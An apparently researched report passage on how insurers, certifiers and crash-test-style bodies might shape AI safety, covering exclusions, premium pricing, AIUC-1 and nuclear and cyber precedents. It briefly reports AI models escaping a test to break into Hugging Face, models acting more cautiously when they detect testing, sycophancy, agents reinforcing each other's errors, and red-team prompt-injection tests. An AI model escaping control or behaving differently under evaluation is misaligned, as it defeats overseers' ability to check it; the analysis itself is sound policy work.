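IIHS has also given the safeguard grades less weight than its crash tests. The grades aren't among the criteria for the 2026 Top Safety Pick awards, the part of its programme with the best evidence of an effect on sales. In September 2026, IIHS gave its top award to the Tesla Model Y, although it had graded both Tesla systems poor when it tested them on an older Model 3. Consumer Reports said it would factor the safeguard ratings into its own scores, which may give carmakers some reason to care about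 them.

Two months after publishing the grades, Kidd wrote that NHTSA's inaction had led IIHS to step "into the role of de facto regulator". Kidd acknowledged in the same article that IIHS can't compel carmakers to make changes and that its ratings don't address every problem with automation. Misuse remains a problem. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress asked federal regulators to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

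### Why insurers may have less leverage over robotaxis

IIHS's influence depends mostly on private car buyers who compare safety ratings, and robotaxis are not sold to them. Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Passengers could still choose the safer company, but they may have only one or two options, and for a short trip they will probably care more about the price and the wait.

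A fleet operator pays for its own crashes, so an insurer could try to influence it through premiums. But a large operator can insure itself. If a fleet expects $20 million in claims a year and an insurer needs 20% of the premium for expenses and profit, the premium would be $25 million ($20 million / 0.8). An operator that could handle the claims itself for less than $5 million would save money by paying ordinary claims directly and buying insurance only against very large losses. Waymo raised $5 billion in October 2026, so it could easily afford to pay its ordinary claims itself.

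An operator that insures itself can be as safe as one that buys insurance. It bears the full cost of each ordinary claim, so there is no moral hazard, and it keeps all the savings from every crash it prevents. Insurers would lose influence, but the public would lose little as long as the operator had enough money to pay its victims. The public would lose more if the operator was short of money or had become careless about rare disasters, because no outside insurer would be checking on it.

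Insurers also know less than the companies they would be trying to influence. For ordinary cars, HLDI's pooled claims gave insurers information that no carmaker had about its rivals' models, or perhaps even about its own after they were sold. A robotaxi operator records every trip, including near misses that never produce a claim, so it can spot a dangerous pattern long before an insurer has enough claims to notice one. An insurer might still be able to compare operators, but only if they shared their data.

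Software also changes after a test. A car's frame stays the same for years after IIHS crashes an identical one, so the grade remains useful for as long as people drive the model. IIHS tested Tesla's systems on software version 2023.7.10, and an owner could have installed a different version before reading the result. Studies of real crashes have the same problem. Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS study span four years of development, so the average crash rate may not describe the software its cars use now. An update could make the cars safer or introduce a new fault, and a later study might take years to detect the difference.

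## How insurers price, exclude and certify AI risks

Driverless cars crash in public, and insurers can compare them with human drivers using decades of claims data. Insurers know far less about the AI that businesses use to answer customers, write code or move money, but many insure it anyway, often unintentionally.

### AI losses in ordinary policies

A company whose chatbot harms a customer may already have insurance for it. Commercial general liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage that a business causes, professional liability insurance pays for bad advice and faulty work, and cyber insurance pays for hacking and data breaches. If a policy doesn't mention AI, it may cover an AI loss like any other. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) says lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which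 plan and act with little human oversight, was silent.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. A business that tests its chatbot carefully therefore pays no less for general liability cover than one that doesn't, so nothing offsets the moral hazard.

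Customers can't rely on silent cover either. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". CSIS explains that if a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does.

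### The new exclusions

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. According to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products and completed work.

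CG 40 47 is broad because it applies to any harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Suppose a factory uses a chatbot to help investigate an accident, and the chatbot overlooks a faulty machine guard that later injures a visitor. The insurer could refuse to pay because the chatbot contributed to the injury, even though the machine contained no AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the insurer would have grounds to refuse if the person suing the company merely alleged that AI was involved.

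By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the standard exclusions or their own versions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion without requiring it to. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. Nobody seems to have published a count of businesses that have lost cover.

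A widely used table exaggerates the gap in insurance cover for AI risks. The table, described by CSIS and adapted from work by the broker Aon, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations (about 80%) as "excluded". But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one type of policy, 98 combinations would still be exclusions, and the business would have no gap.

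Insurers will probably add exclusions specifically for AI agents. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting wording for them.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses and promises to pay for them. The examples below come from CSIS.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit per customer, where published |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Not given |
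| Armilla, backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents; the voice company ElevenLabs is a customer | $50 million |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI | Not given |
| AXA XL (an addition to cyber policies, since 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU AI Act | Not given |
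| CFC | Explicit AI cover added to seven existing products in June 2026 | Not given |

AXA XL offers its cover only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that only uses ChatGPT can't buy it. An insurer can check how a customer built and tested its own model, but most businesses use other companies' models, which the insurer can't easily inspect.

Trout and colleagues call the early products expensive and often narrow, but actual premiums are hard to find. The closest public evidence is a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for cover that explicitly included generative AI. Their answers are weak evidence of what insurers need to charge.

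The developers of the largest models have a bigger gap in their insurance cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but it faces claims in the billions. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

### Setting a price without past claims

An auto insurer can look up how often a given model of car has crashed. An AI insurer has few claims to look up, and they go out of date quickly because customers keep changing their systems. Trout and colleagues propose building the price from other information:

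premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can often estimate it from similar human mistakes, since a chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal problem as an employee who does. They can also hire people to attack the system (red teaming) to find out how bad a failure could get. If attackers who try for weeks can't make an agent transfer money, the insurer can worry less about very large thefts.

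Probability is how often the system fails in normal use. Instead of claims history, the insurer uses a performance evaluation, which counts the errors the customer's own system makes on realistic tasks. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, allow comparison between models but may have little to do with the customer's business.

Exposure is how much the customer uses the system. Revenue is a poor substitute, because one company might handle a thousand AI conversations a year and another of the same size a million. The system factor adjusts the price for features such as human approval of payments, and the sector factor adjusts it for the higher stakes in fields like finance. The accumulation factor reflects the chance that one model fails at many customers at once.

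Insurers use a questionnaire to learn about many of these features. They might ask whether the agent acts or only recommends, who is responsible for it, and whether that person understands its safeguards. Customers often answer wrongly, sometimes by mistake, which is one reason for insurers to run tests as well.

Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, each use an AI agent built on the same developer's model to handle 500,000 customer conversations a year. An insurer tests each agent in 10,000 simulated conversations. It assumes that one in 100 serious errors leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $5,000.

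| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the test | 4 | 20 |
| Expected serious errors a year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected claims a year | 2 | 10 |
| Expected cost of claims | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| System factor | 0.8 (staff approve transfers) | 1.0 (no approval) |
| Sector factor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Accumulation factor | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Premium, with a 20% margin | $15,000 | $93,750 |

If Birch reduced its error rate to Alder's and changed nothing else, its premium would fall to $18,750. Birch would save money if the better safeguards cost less than $75,000 a year. Unlike the driver in the car example, Birch controls much of the product that the insurer is pricing, so a lower premium rewards the company that can make the change.

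The prices are less exact than they look. Four errors in 10,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 10 per 10,000, which would put Alder's premium between roughly $4,000 and $38,000. The test also doesn't measure how many errors become claims. If one error in 50 actually led to a claim, both premiums should double. Testing therefore supports charging Birch more than Alder, but it is less reliable for setting the amount either should pay.

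Rare failures are harder still. An error that happens once in a million conversations would probably not appear in the test, but at this volume each bank could expect one about every two years. If one such error cost $20 million, it would matter far more than all the ordinary claims together. Red teaming might find the problem, but only if the testers thought to look for it.

The accumulation factor also works oddly, adding $3,000 to Alder's premium and $18,750 to Birch's even though both banks use the same model and a fault in it could hit them equally hard. A separate charge for each model, based on how many of the insurer's customers depend on it, would make more sense. Trout and colleagues present the formula only as a sketch, and say that for now insurers mostly handle accumulation risk with low limits and exclusions.

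Insurers in other fields reward good safeguards. Premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. No comparable figures seem to be public for AI.

### AIUC-1 and its rivals

Testing every applicant from scratch is expensive, so insurers would like to rely on certificates. AIUC launched a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society.

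To earn a certificate, a company has to pass both an audit and technical tests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards body, audits the company's policies, processes and operational controls. Schellman, an audit firm, was the first auditor accredited for AIUC's standard. In the technical tests, testers attack the agent, for example by giving it a document with hidden instructions to ignore its rules. The company must meet set scores, and testers repeat the evaluations every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter to keep up with new models and new attacks.

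ElevenLabs was the first company to get insurance backed by the AIUC-1 certificate. Its voice agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the agents do when ElevenLabs' customers use them. ElevenLabs said the certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to write the cover. However, it is hard to establish which insurers other than AIUC rely on AIUC-1, or how much a certificate lowers a premium.

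The two best-known alternatives, ISO 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are broader and less specific. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office. The comparison below follows Trout and colleagues.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
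| First released | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Subject | How an organisation manages any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system, with a supplement on generative AI | AI agents that businesses deploy |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing | Required, with no pass mark | Recommended, with no pass mark | Required, with minimum scores |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Every quarter |
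| False outputs | No specific rule, only a general duty to check that systems work | Names the problem and suggests safeguards | Requires specific safeguards, such as citations that users can see, and outside testing |

An insurer pricing Birch's agent would learn more from AIUC-1 than from ISO 42001, because an ISO 42001 certificate could confirm that the bank has a testing process without revealing that the agent made 20 serious errors. But a company with many kinds of AI might prefer ISO 42001, which covers all of them and doesn't change every three months. American courts may care most about the NIST framework. Trout and colleagues expect judges to use it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, as they have used NIST's cybersecurity framework.

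AIUC has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, sells insurance to companies that meet it, and gains if the standard becomes popular. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, warns that the standard is a commercial initiative by one small company. The comparison in the table has the same conflict, since three of the people who wrote it, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this, and their co-authors reviewed the comparison for fairness without endorsing AIUC-1.

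AIUC's founders see combining insurance with certification as a strength. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can require particular steps for certification. An ordinary auditor loses little if a certified product fails, whereas an insurer has to pay. That is a good argument if AIUC bears a substantial part of the losses. If other insurers bear most of them, AIUC could gain more from issuing certificates than it would lose from issuing a bad one. IIHS has less incentive to be lenient because it doesn't sell anything to the carmakers whose cars it grades.

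### What happened with cyber insurance

The strongest case against relying on AI insurers comes from cyber insurance, where insurers tried something similar. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market. Many in government and industry hoped that insurers would use claims records to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

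Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. The market grew, but insurers struggled to find out how secure their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry. Under that pricing, if Alder and Birch had the same revenue, each would pay about $54,000, and Birch wouldn't lower its premium by fixing its agent.

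Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums afterwards. This suggests that their claims records were less useful than people had expected in 2012.

Cyber insurers' records were so poor partly because lawyers controlled the investigations. After a breach, the customer calls the insurer's hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer, who brings in technical investigators. Because written findings could help people who sue the customer, the lawyer may not want anyone to record or share them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that, as a result, even insurers' own claims files don't always show which safeguards were in place. Insurers may therefore pay for a breach without learning how to prevent another.

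This can make financial sense for the insurer. In a 2015 study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detection and investigation. A good lawyer could reduce the legal costs immediately, while better security would mostly reduce future claims, possibly after the customer had moved to another insurer.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurance. Companies usually don't have to report AI incidents, few insurers employ people who can assess a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. An insurer that demanded thorough tests might lose customers to one that only asked for a short form. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests rather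 than wait for insurers to do so.

### Replies to the cyber comparison

Defenders of cyber insurance cite multi-factor authentication first. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers spread it, but think they could have done it much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware attacks. When insurers were competing hard for customers, they had little power to impose requirements on them.

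Trout and colleagues also cite cyber insurance statistics as evidence that careful insurers reduce losses. The best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers paid out an average of 29% of premiums in claims, more than 20 percentage points below the figure for the whole market. The gap between these insurers and the worst-performing quarter widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread.

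The gap in results between the best and worst insurers is weak evidence that insurers reduce their customers' losses. Some insurers would have few claims in any given year by luck, so ranking them by results guarantees a gap. An insurer can also get good results by turning away risky customers, who then suffer the same attacks with another insurer or with none. A survey of German businesses is more relevant because it compares losses directly. Over four years, losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful, and the survey alone can't separate that from the insurers' influence.

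AI insurers don't have to depend on past claims. A tester can run an AI agent through thousands of conversations in a day and count the mistakes, without waiting for anyone to be harmed or for a lawyer to release a report. Error rates are also less sensitive than details of a security breach, which could help the next attacker. Insurers that require testing could still lose customers to insurers with shorter application forms, but a certificate might reduce this problem because one set of tests could satisfy several insurers.

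Even so, tests can't replace investigations of real incidents, which reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Trout and colleagues expect lawyers to be an obstacle here too, and want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. CSIS, which accepts much of the criticism of cyber insurers, also wants a national incident database and independent bodies to verify how companies manage AI. The two sides want much the same incident reporting but disagree about whether insurers would do much with the information.

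### Effects on AI products so far

There seems to be no documented case in which a premium, a policy condition or an exclusion led a company to make an AI product safer. The closest case is ElevenLabs, whose voice agents passed the tests for a certificate. The company may well have fixed faults in the agents to pass, but the agents may also have been good enough to pass from the start. A list of the faults it fixed, with error rates before and after, would be good evidence that the certificate improved the product.

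Exclusions could make companies more careful, because a business without cover bears the whole loss. But a company that wrongly believes it is covered has as little reason to take care as an insured one, and still bears the loss itself. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether they are covered. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, makes a similar point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026).

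CSIS predicts that businesses will adopt AI more slowly if exclusions become normal. That hasn't obviously happened. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, and Trout and colleagues expected faster growth in 2026, the year the standard exclusions took effect. Slower adoption would prevent some harm, but it wouldn't make any product safer, and it would affect careful businesses as much as careless ones.

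Insurance mostly puts pressure on deployers. The standard exclusions apply to ordinary business policies, and AIUC-1 contains no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. The contract terms that limit recovery actions also shift costs to deployers. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at a year's fees, and developers that promise to cover copyright claims don't cover claims over injuries, discrimination or defamation.

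Developers face lawsuits, some very large, but their insurance covers too little of the cost for insurers to have much influence over them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive might help a developer set money aside for claims, but it wouldn't give an outside insurer a reason to inspect the developer's model.

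Insurers could still put pressure on developers by influencing which models customers choose. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books and other texts from models of similar ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had used different safeguards. If Birch's insurer could show that the underlying model caused half of the Birch agent's errors, and quoted a lower premium for using a rival developer's model, Birch would have a reason to switch. The first developer would then lose a customer because of those errors, even though its contract had protected it from paying for them.

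## Whether a shared AI testing body could work like crash testing

An insurer that wanted to steer customers toward safer AI models would first have to compare the models on the market. Auto insurers share the cost of comparing cars by jointly funding IIHS, and some writers want a similar body for AI.

### Two proposals

AI labs know far more about their models than regulators do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, it didn't share useful details of the model's design, training data or computing power. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed a body modelled on IIHS to narrow this gap. It would test AI models and track their effects on society but wouldn't regulate anyone.

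Frazier thinks the consortium would have to keep changing its tests as models changed, hire experts who could earn much more at an AI lab, and win enough public trust to oppose both companies and regulators. IIHS built that trust partly by checking carmakers' public claims. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, IIHS showed that the new cars cost more to repair after the same impacts.

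AI insurers could fund the consortium, if enough of them emerge. Frazier also suggests a trust set up by the largest labs, like the one that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, or funding through the Federal Reserve, which would avoid annual budget votes in Congress. A trust would protect the consortium only if the labs couldn't take the money back after a bad result.

Frazier's choice of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a model test is less convincing. The corpus measures progress toward human-level AI, but a buyer can't tell from a model's reasoning ability whether it is safe.

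In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called for insurers and reinsurers to set up a body like IIHS or the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, which tests houses in a wind tunnel. The new body would study failures that hit many policyholders at once. Such failures could come from a fault in a popular model, an outage at any of the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud computing, or a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

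Agents can also make each other's mistakes worse. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study failures among groups of agents full-time, and want the new body to help develop protections such as circuit breakers, which would halt groups of agents that start behaving strangely, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

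The two proposals borrow different parts of IIHS's work. Frazier's consortium would publish comparisons between models, but insurers might not pay for it. Insurers would fund the body that Trout and colleagues propose, but it would mainly produce research and shared protections rather than grades for buyers.

### What existed by December 2026

News and web searches found no AI testing body that insurers fund together, although a small or little-publicised one could exist. The closest thing to crash testing is the Youth AI Safety Institute, which explicitly copies the approach. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates films, games and apps for families, launched it in May. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute started with a budget of $20 million a year.

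The Youth AI Safety Institute tests AI products that children use. According to its website, human experts try to provoke failures through long conversations and situations specific to young people. The institute plans to give developers open-source tests they can run themselves, and it publishes its results for parents.

In *We're crash-testing AI*, the Youth AI Safety Institute lists its funders as philanthropists, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The list includes no insurers, and some of the funders are connected to companies whose products the institute tests. The institute says that it alone controls its results, and its conflict-of-interest policy keeps funders' current employees off its advisory board.

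The published grades don't suggest that donations buy approval. Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", Claude "moderate risk" and Grok "unacceptable risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The institute also concluded that ChatGPT's mode for teenagers doesn't do what OpenAI promised. But a bad grade could cost an AI company money and lead it to stop donating. The insurers behind IIHS don't have this conflict of interest.

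### What crash testing depends on

The car arrangement works because six premises hold, at least roughly:

1. Insurers pay for much of the harm.
2. The harm happens often enough to study.
3. A test result predicts how much harm a product does in ordinary use.
4. The results are public, and buyers can compare them.
5. Manufacturers improve their products in response.
6. Rival insurers will pay for research that helps all of them.

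Auto insurers pay for crashes, though not for all the harm crashes do to society. Insurers' financial stake in AI safety is less secure. CSIS expects them to exclude some or all uses of AI when existing business policies come up for renewal, and an insurer that excludes a loss saves nothing by preventing it. If insurers spent $20 million a year on a testing body that cut their AI claims by 5%, they would need $400 million a year in AI claims to break even. They may already pay that much, but they can't easily tell, because most of the policies involved don't mention AI.

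Car crashes are common enough for HLDI to report on the latest models every year, according to IIHS. AI failures are becoming more common. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from the year before, according to Trout and colleagues. But AI failures are easier to overlook than car crashes, and many leave no record, because an agent can appear to work normally while giving plausible wrong answers.

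Existing incident counts are hard to interpret. AIUC calculated that incidents fell by about 80% relative to AI use between 2023 and 2025, because each year its index of incidents doubled while its index of use grew 4.5-fold (2² / 4.5² ≈ 0.2). The data are noisy, and better models may not explain the whole drop, because people may also have learned which tasks to trust them with. A standard test could help by giving old and new models the same tasks.

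Insurers can learn from rarer events if they pool their records. In the Closed Claims Project, malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists studied past claims to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other changes in medicine may also have contributed. At the earlier rate, a hospital with 5,000 patients a year would have had about one death every two years, too few to reveal a pattern. The project is a useful precedent for AI because it relied on claims files instead of anything like a crash test.

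### Whether a test can predict harm

People die less often in cars that do well in IIHS's crash tests, but the side test missed some dangerous impacts. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles*, examined 110 cases of serious injury in cars with a good side grade. Many of the crashes were more severe than the test or hit the car farther forward. They judged that moving the test impact forward was relevant to 28% of the cases, and that making the test more severe was relevant to 17%. IIHS could therefore improve the test by comparing it with detailed records of real injuries.

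AI models have no equivalent of a typical side crash. The same model might tutor a child, write software and approve payments, and each company that uses it adds its own instructions, tools and safeguards. In the earlier example, the banks Alder and Birch used the same model, but Birch's agent made five times as many serious errors. A single grade for the model would have hidden that difference. A testing body would do better to test finished products, or to grade models separately for particular uses, such as conversations with teenagers.

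Models can also behave differently under test. A model might detect signs that a conversation is artificial and act more cautiously than it would with a real user. Cars have had this problem too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Crash tests are less exposed to this problem because a car's steel frame responds to an impact the same way whether or not it is a test. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave better under test without anyone intending it, so even its developer might not know.

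Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. An AI testing body would similarly have to check its results against records of real use. Developers and deployers hold most of those records, and their customers may not want outsiders to read them.

### How quickly tests go out of date

About 90% of rated vehicles had a good side grade by the 2012 model year, roughly nine years after IIHS introduced the test, according to Schumacher and colleagues. In November 2019, IIHS acknowledged that the grades no longer helped buyers tell cars apart and announced plans for a harder test (IIHS, 2019). It introduced that test in 2021 and ran the old one until 2022, according to its timeline.

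AI agents have improved much faster on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This comparison is loose because one figure is the share of vehicles with a good grade and the other is the best agent's score. The index also measures capability, not safety, and a more capable agent can do more damage if people trust it with bigger jobs. But the comparison gives an idea of how soon a test could become outdated. If a testing body took as long to replace a test as IIHS did with the side test, the new test might be designed for agents that were no longer in use.

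Individual products change even faster. Duffy points out that AI models can gain new capabilities and risks every week or month. A body that took two months to test a product updated monthly would always be grading an old version. It could automate many of its tests and repeat them after each update, but it would still need people to look for new kinds of failure.

Fast updates also let an AI developer replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. Better car designs reach the road slowly because drivers keep their cars for years. HLDI found that by 2018, fifteen years after the side test began, only 49% of registered vehicles had a good side grade. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. No carmaker could have fixed every car so quickly, although a testing body would have had only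 that week to find the problem and warn people.

### Whether developers would respond

IIHS can buy a car, test it, and publish the grade without the carmaker's permission. A testing body could do much the same with a chatbot sold to the public. But it would need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and a company's cooperation to test an agent it uses only internally.

Developers would probably care about the results, since they already compare their models on benchmarks. John Giannandrea, formerly Apple's head of AI strategy and now an adviser to the youth institute, told Duffy that people need an equivalent benchmark for harm. Business customers can also change models more easily than a family can replace its car. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails.

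But customers may not want the safer product. IIHS's grades for partial automation had little visible effect on carmakers, perhaps because drivers dislike frequent alerts. Users may also dislike a chatbot that refuses requests or keeps asking whether they're sure.

Developers could also train their models to pass a published test without making them safer in other situations, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. A testing body could keep some questions secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the test was fair.

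### Whether rival insurers would pay

Insurers could afford a testing body. The youth institute's $20 million budget is close to the $23 million a year that insurers contributed on average to IIHS and HLDI over 26 years. Work on the largest models could cost more because it needs a lot of computing power. Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the chipmaker promised Britain $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI security research, or $50 million a year, which doesn't include researchers' pay.

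Getting insurers to cooperate may be harder. In a new market, they tend to keep claims data to themselves because they hope to price risks better than their rivals. US antitrust law doesn't prevent them from pooling this data, according to Trout and colleagues, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows it. Major cyber insurers didn't form a joint data company, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to gain less from hoarding data, because it goes out of date within months. They may be right, but going out of date so quickly also makes the data less valuable to share, so insurers might not bother to collect it. Tests are a more promising joint project, because insurers can rerun them when the models change. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to organise the cooperation. IIHS's history supports that approach, since trade associations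 founded it.

### Other ways to organise testing

Insurers have also used methods other than published grades to make things safer. The table compares IIHS with other arrangements, including one that has only been proposed.

| Body | Who pays | How it gets access | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Auto insurers | Buys cars | Anyone |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers at first; manufacturers now pay for certification | Manufacturers submit products | The public sees which products pass |
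| American Nuclear Insurers | Nuclear operators, through premiums | Inspects the plants it insures | Mainly the operators |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear operators | Inspects its members' plants | Mainly its members; in exceptional cases, the regulator |
| Proposed mutual for AI developers | The developers | Could make inspection a condition of cover | Depends on its rules and the law |
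| METR | Mostly donors | Can test models on sale; needs permission for unreleased ones | Anyone, subject to any terms it accepted in return for access |
| British and US government institutes | Taxpayers | Can test models on sale; generally rely on agreements for unreleased ones | Anyone, subject to those agreements and secrecy rules |

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. No law required its approval, but insurers and retailers came to look for its mark, and building codes later required certified equipment. In 1995 Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. It published a standard in late 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required the device in 1999.

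American homes had more than 63,000 fires involving electrical failure in 1996 and about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%. The device probably helped, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of newer wiring and appliances. It took four years to go from investigation to requirement, which was quick for electrical equipment but would be slow for AI.

One advantage of certification for AI agents is that the company has to cooperate to get the mark, so testers can examine a finished product with its actual tools and safeguards. AIUC-1 takes this approach. But a certificate only shows that a product met the minimum, and a company that has passed has little reason to do better. Published grades can keep pressure on companies to improve by showing which of them did best.

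### Nuclear insurance

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring catastrophes. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on liability cover for US nuclear plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the monopoly avoids the free-rider problem.

Nuclear insurers also estimated risk well with very few accidents to study. They put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, and later research found this to be the right order of magnitude, as Trout and colleagues report. A government report from the same period put it at 1 in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one serious incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers understood how a reactor could fail much better than anyone understands how an AI model could.

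Nuclear operators also monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, requires its members to join the institute. When managers at one company ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This case suggests that an inspector that rarely publishes anything can still have a lot of power, as long as someone with authority acts on its warnings.

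Insurers would pay only a small part of the cost of a major nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Insurers therefore provide less than 4% of the private money.

### Compulsory cover and a mutual for AI developers

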